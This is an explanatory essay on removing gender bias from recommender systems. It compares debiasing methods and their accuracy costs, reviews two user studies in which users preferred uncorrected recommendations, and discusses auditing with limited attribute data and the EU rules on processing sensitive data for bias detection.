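A company can instead balance the training data by keeping equal numbers of women and men and discarding the rest. When Islam and colleagues tested this on the neural recommender without pre-training, the gender ratio for careers fell from 1.28 to 1.15, but accuracy fell from 57.0% to 44.3%. MovieLens has far more men than women, so balancing it discards a lot of data. Balancing also doesn't remove differences in taste between women and men, which remain in the four-user table even though it has two of each.

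### What each method needs and costs

All these methods require the gender of at least some users. A projection or linear eraser fitted on a sample can correct any user's vector, including that of a new user who hasn't stated a gender. The autoencoders can do the same once trained with an adversary. Yu and colleagues' method adjusts each user's vector individually, so a new user requires further calibration.

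| Method | Other requirements | Guarantee | Measured cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single projection | Finished vectors | Equal group averages, if it removes the difference of averages | Almost none for careers and majors |
| Repeated projection | A new classifier each round | No linear classifier beats guessing on the fitted data, if it runs to completion | Not measured here for recommenders; loses a dimension per round |
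| Linear erasure | Finished vectors and their covariance | Equal group averages with the smallest possible edit | Grows with the link between task and attribute, in image tests |
| Adversarial training | Retraining the recommender | None | 2–5% of NDCG in its developers' tests, 30% in Yu and colleagues' |
| Editing vectors to reduce information | Finished vectors and a limit on their movement | None on how much information remains | 3% of NDCG on average |
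| Changing histories | A choice of items to add or remove | None | Depends on how many items change |

Linear erasure is a sensible first attempt for a service that already has a trained recommender. It takes little compute, changes the vectors as little as possible, and has a guarantee that is easy to check. If a non-linear attacker can still recover the attribute for new users, adversarial training may remove more, but the service has to test the result with attackers that were not used in training.

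An attacker may not have access to the vectors. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2026) tests defences against an attacker who sees only which films the system recommends to each user, and who uses links between films and demographic traits to guess the user's gender, birth year and occupation. A defence that works on the vectors has to be tested separately against this kind of attack.

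## What correction costs users and what measurement requires

Offline tests measure how well a corrected system predicts choices people have already made, not whether they like what it recommends. Two studies asked users directly, and in both, users on average preferred the uncorrected recommendations.

### College majors for 202 students

In 2021, Wang and colleagues tested their recommender of college majors on 202 students at a US university. Each student rated 48 well-known items, such as books and films, and received three suggested majors. The researchers randomly assigned women and men to one of two systems. The gender-aware system used a model trained only on people of the student's own gender. The debiased system used a model trained on people of both genders and removed gender from the user vectors by projection.

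The students then said whether they would consider each major as a future career. A "yes" counted as 1, "I don't know" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The average was significantly higher statistically for the gender-aware system (0.372) than for the debiased one (0.279). With three majors per student, the difference amounts to about one fewer "yes" for every three or four students under the debiased system.

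The gender-aware system recommended computer science only to men, while the debiased system recommended it about equally often to men (4.8% of suggestions) and women (4.1%). Yet in the offline test, debiasing had reduced non-parity unfairness by only 2%, from 1.1445 to 1.1188.

Wang and colleagues think the students' own biases partly explain the result. Average acceptance was 0.364 for majors that students thought their own gender dominated, 0.23 for majors they thought the other gender dominated, and 0.342 for the rest, mostly majors for which students couldn't name a dominant gender.

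This pattern is too weak to explain the whole 0.093 gap between the systems. Replacing a major from the first group with one from the second lowers expected acceptance by 0.134, so the debiased system would have had to make this swap in 69% of its recommendations to produce that gap. Computer science, which showed one of the clearest changes, made up only about 4% of recommendations to women.

The students were also a poor group for the test because 82% had already settled on a major and said they were unlikely to change. Only about 37 were still open to suggestions, and such a system could help them most.

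Neither system predicted majors well. On Facebook users held out of training, the gender-aware system's top three suggestions had an NDCG of 0.0009, and the debiased system's had 0.0050. Choosing three of the 1,380 majors at random would score about 0.0015. The students therefore preferred the gender-aware system even though it had done worse offline.

### Three objections to the comparison

Krause and colleagues criticise the study on three grounds. First, the debiased model had more training data. Since 60% of the Facebook users were women, it was trained on data from 67% more people than the women's model and 150% more than the men's. Its better offline accuracy therefore doesn't show that removing gender leaves recommendations just as accurate.

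Second, the debiased model left out the intercept, a constant that reflects each major's general popularity. The model therefore reduced popularity bias as well as gender bias, so the students may have been reacting to either change. They may have been less willing to consider an obscure major than a familiar one like psychology.

Their third objection is to non-parity unfairness, which can fall even when the rankings don't change. A weak correction could therefore have passed the offline test. In Krause and colleagues' data, projection was the weakest of the three corrections they tried.

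The missing intercept is the most serious problem for the user study, because it could explain the students' preference without reference to gender. The extra training data should have made the debiased suggestions better, so it can't explain why students liked them less.

### The repeat with a stronger correction

Krause and colleagues repeated the experiment with adult education courses, using the same basic model for both systems. Their correction, called gender deconfounding, gives each course two extra constants during training:

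$$s_{ui} = p_u \cdot q_i + c_i + g_u\,c_i^{W} + (1-g_u)\,c_i^{M}$$

Here $s_{ui}$ is the score of course $i$ for user $u$, $c_i$ is the course's general popularity, and $g_u$ is 1 for women and 0 for men. The constants $c_i^{W}$ and $c_i^{M}$ absorb the average difference between women's and men's choices. The system drops both constants when it makes recommendations. A woman who likes baking can still get the vegan cake course, but its score no longer rises just because other women like it. Dropping the constants narrowed the average ranking gap between women and men from 3.8 places to 1.4 in offline tests, with no significant loss of accuracy.

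The researchers recruited native German speakers online in April 2024 and kept 762 of 801 responses. Each participant made ten choices, each time picking one of four randomly drawn courses. The system then recommended courses from another set of 50. Half the participants got the standard recommender and half the corrected one.

Half of each group also read a short explanation of gender bias, which said that the recommender they were about to see had been cleared of gender stereotypes. This was untrue for those who got the standard recommender, but deceiving them let the researchers separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the recommendations.

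Participants rated their top five courses and the overall quality of the recommendations on seven-point scales. The paper shows the average ratings only in charts, but its statistical tables imply roughly these effects of the correction, assuming groups of equal size:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the recommendations | −0.5 | +0.05 |
| Satisfaction with the courses | −0.4 | +0.03 |

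Women rated the standard recommendations significantly higher than the corrected ones, while men showed no significant preference. The correction lowered women's ratings by nearly 0.4 standard deviations on both measures, a substantial drop given that it had shown almost no loss in offline tests. Across all users, the correction explains less than 1% of the variation in ratings, and the difference between women's and men's reactions explains about another 1%. These figures understate the effect on women because they include the men, whose ratings barely changed.

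The corrected system still personalised its recommendations. Participants ranked ten courses, five from near the top of their system's predictions and five from the bottom. On average, their own top five included between 3.6 and 3.8 of the five courses their system had ranked higher, whichever system they used. Random recommendations would have averaged 2.5.

The explanation of gender bias had no significant effect. The tables imply that it raised the quality rating by about 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.3, so a short text is unlikely to have a large benefit. The idea of including an explanation came from a follow-up survey to the first study, in which 20 participants said such information would increase their trust.

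It is unclear why only women preferred the standard system. Women made up 74% of the 284 people whose choices trained the model, so they may have disliked the correction because they were the majority. The standard system had learned more about their tastes than about men's, so the correction could worsen their recommendations more. Krause and colleagues suggest training one model mostly on women's choices and another mostly on men's to test whether the preference comes from gender or from being in the majority.

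### Liking a recommendation and benefiting from it

These ratings measure immediate satisfaction. Nobody in either study took a course or changed their major, so we don't know whether the correction left anyone worse off. In the German training data, women more often chose sports courses, mainly yoga and Pilates, while men more often chose soft skills, which included leadership. A woman who is shown a leadership course in place of Pilates may rate the list lower, but the course may later raise her earnings. Or she may ignore it and have one fewer course she wants. A provider could find out by randomly assigning users to the corrected or uncorrected system and recording who enrols, who finishes and who is glad of it a year later.

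The ratings may also reflect the stereotypes that the correction is meant to counter. If a woman has always heard that engineering is for men, her lack of interest in it is weak evidence that it wouldn't suit her. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers may need to "nudge" people to accept debiased suggestions. But they also point out that an unbiased person might avoid a field, expecting discrimination there. That is a reasonable response to a real problem, and changing the recommendations doesn't make the workplace fairer.

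Others would call it paternalistic to override people's stated tastes. A woman who keeps choosing Pilates has shown the system what she wants. If the provider shows her something else because it thinks her upbringing shaped her choice, it replaces her judgement with its own, probably without telling her. Every taste has a cause, so the same argument could justify overriding almost any preference. In the German study, women also bore the whole measured loss, while men gained almost nothing.

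I find this objection persuasive against some corrections but not others.

Gender deconfounding removes only the estimated effect of gender, so the woman's own ten choices still shape her list. She is no longer recommended Pilates just because other women like it, which doesn't overrule her own preferences. Projection is harder to defend because it can also remove information about a person's own taste. A provider can avoid much of the conflict by adding an unfamiliar course without removing her favourites, or by letting her turn the correction on and off.

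### How much attribute data an audit needs

An auditor needs to know which users are women and which are men to calculate an association score. Spotify had this information for the 19,000 listeners in the podcast study. Many services never ask for gender, and asking about religion, ethnicity or sexuality is more intrusive.

Measurement requires only a sample of users, however. Suppose a podcast's cosine similarities with individual users have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. With 200 women and 200 men, the standard error of its association score is 0.03, so a true score of 0.1 would be detectable. With 9,500 of each, the standard error falls to 0.004. A few hundred volunteers could therefore be enough to detect strong associations, provided they resemble the other users. They may not, particularly if people who fear discrimination are less willing to take part.

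### Guessing the missing labels

A company without labels could infer them. Krause and colleagues cite research that predicted gender precisely even from anonymised résumés. But inferred labels can distort an audit in either direction, as the example of 100 women and 100 men shows. In that example, 60% of the women and 30% of the men like a genre, a gap of 30 percentage points.

Suppose a classifier labels 65% of each gender correctly and its mistakes are unrelated to taste. Of the people it labels female, 49.5% like the genre, compared with 40.5% of those it labels male, so the measured gap is only 9 points. Suppose instead that the classifier labels everyone who likes the genre female and everyone else male. It is still right for 65% of people, but the measured gap is 100 points.

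If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to taste, an auditor who knows the error rates can correct the result. Here, dividing the measured 9 by 0.3 recovers the true 30. But estimating the error rates requires some real labels, and the correction fails when the classifier learns from the same behaviour that the audit examines, because its mistakes are then related to taste. For example, an audit that infers gender from listening and then measures how much listening differs by gender will partly measure the classifier's assumptions.

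Inference also creates information that people may have chosen not to give. Asking volunteers avoids this and gives more reliable labels.

### People outside the two groups

Both user studies left non-binary people out of the comparison. Wang and colleagues gave the debiased system to all five students who were non-binary or didn't state their gender, so the study doesn't show how they would have reacted to the other system. This uneven assignment can't have caused the difference in acceptance, because each system had about 100 students. Even if all five had rejected every major, the other students given the debiased system would have had an average acceptance of only 0.29. Krause and colleagues excluded anyone who didn't identify as male or female because their study was about stereotypes of women and men.

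*Evaluating Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation Models* lists the use of only two genders as a limitation and explains that bias is easier to measure between two groups. Average cosines can be computed for any number of groups, so the main difficulty is having too few people in the small ones. If 2% of users are non-binary, a sample of 200 contains about four of them, and their average cosine has a standard error of 0.15 under the same assumptions as before. A sample of 19,000 would contain about 380, which would reduce the standard error to 0.015.

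Even in a larger sample, the average for "non-binary" users may describe few of them, because the category covers people with very different identities and tastes. Publishing results for a very small group could also help someone identify its members.

### What European law allows

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Processing of special categories of personal data*, generally prohibits companies from processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

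Gender and age aren't among the special categories of data in Article 9 of the GDPR, though the ordinary rules for personal data still apply to them. A company therefore needs an Article 9 exception to audit its recommender for ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, but not for gender. Guessing these attributes is unlikely to avoid the rule, because the prohibition covers data "revealing" them, however the company obtained the data.

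One exception is explicit consent, which suits an audit based on volunteers, although EU or national law can rule it out in some cases. Another comes from the EU's AI Act, which originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

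The processing must be strictly necessary, and a company has to meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work.
2. The company limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the company documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
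5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data wouldn't have worked.

For systems that aren't high-risk, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, which include recommenders that learn from reactions to their own recommendations. An audit of job recommendations by ethnicity could plausibly qualify. It would be harder to justify an audit that only tests whether some podcasts are more closely associated with one religion than another.

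The conditions also affect who can do the audit and how often. The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent a company from giving the data to outside researchers under this exception, although the company could still publish the resulting scores. The deletion rule suits a single correction better than continuous monitoring, because a recommender that retrains every day could learn the association again after the company has deleted the data used to detect it.

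These rules were controversial before the EU adopted them. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended that such processing still be allowed only when strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards. The final text largely follows this advice. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected that the proposal made it easier to process sensitive data instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users, which it considered especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination. But a company can't check directly whether its system disadvantages disabled people without knowing who some of them are.

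EDF's complaint about weak duties is harder to answer. Article 4a explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk. Another part of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to do so, but the European Union has postponed that duty to December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and to August 2028 for those covered by product safety law. Equality law can require monitoring sooner. The Dutch institute held that Meta should have monitored its job advertisements for gender bias. Article 9 doesn't protect gender, so Meta could have done this without Article 4a.
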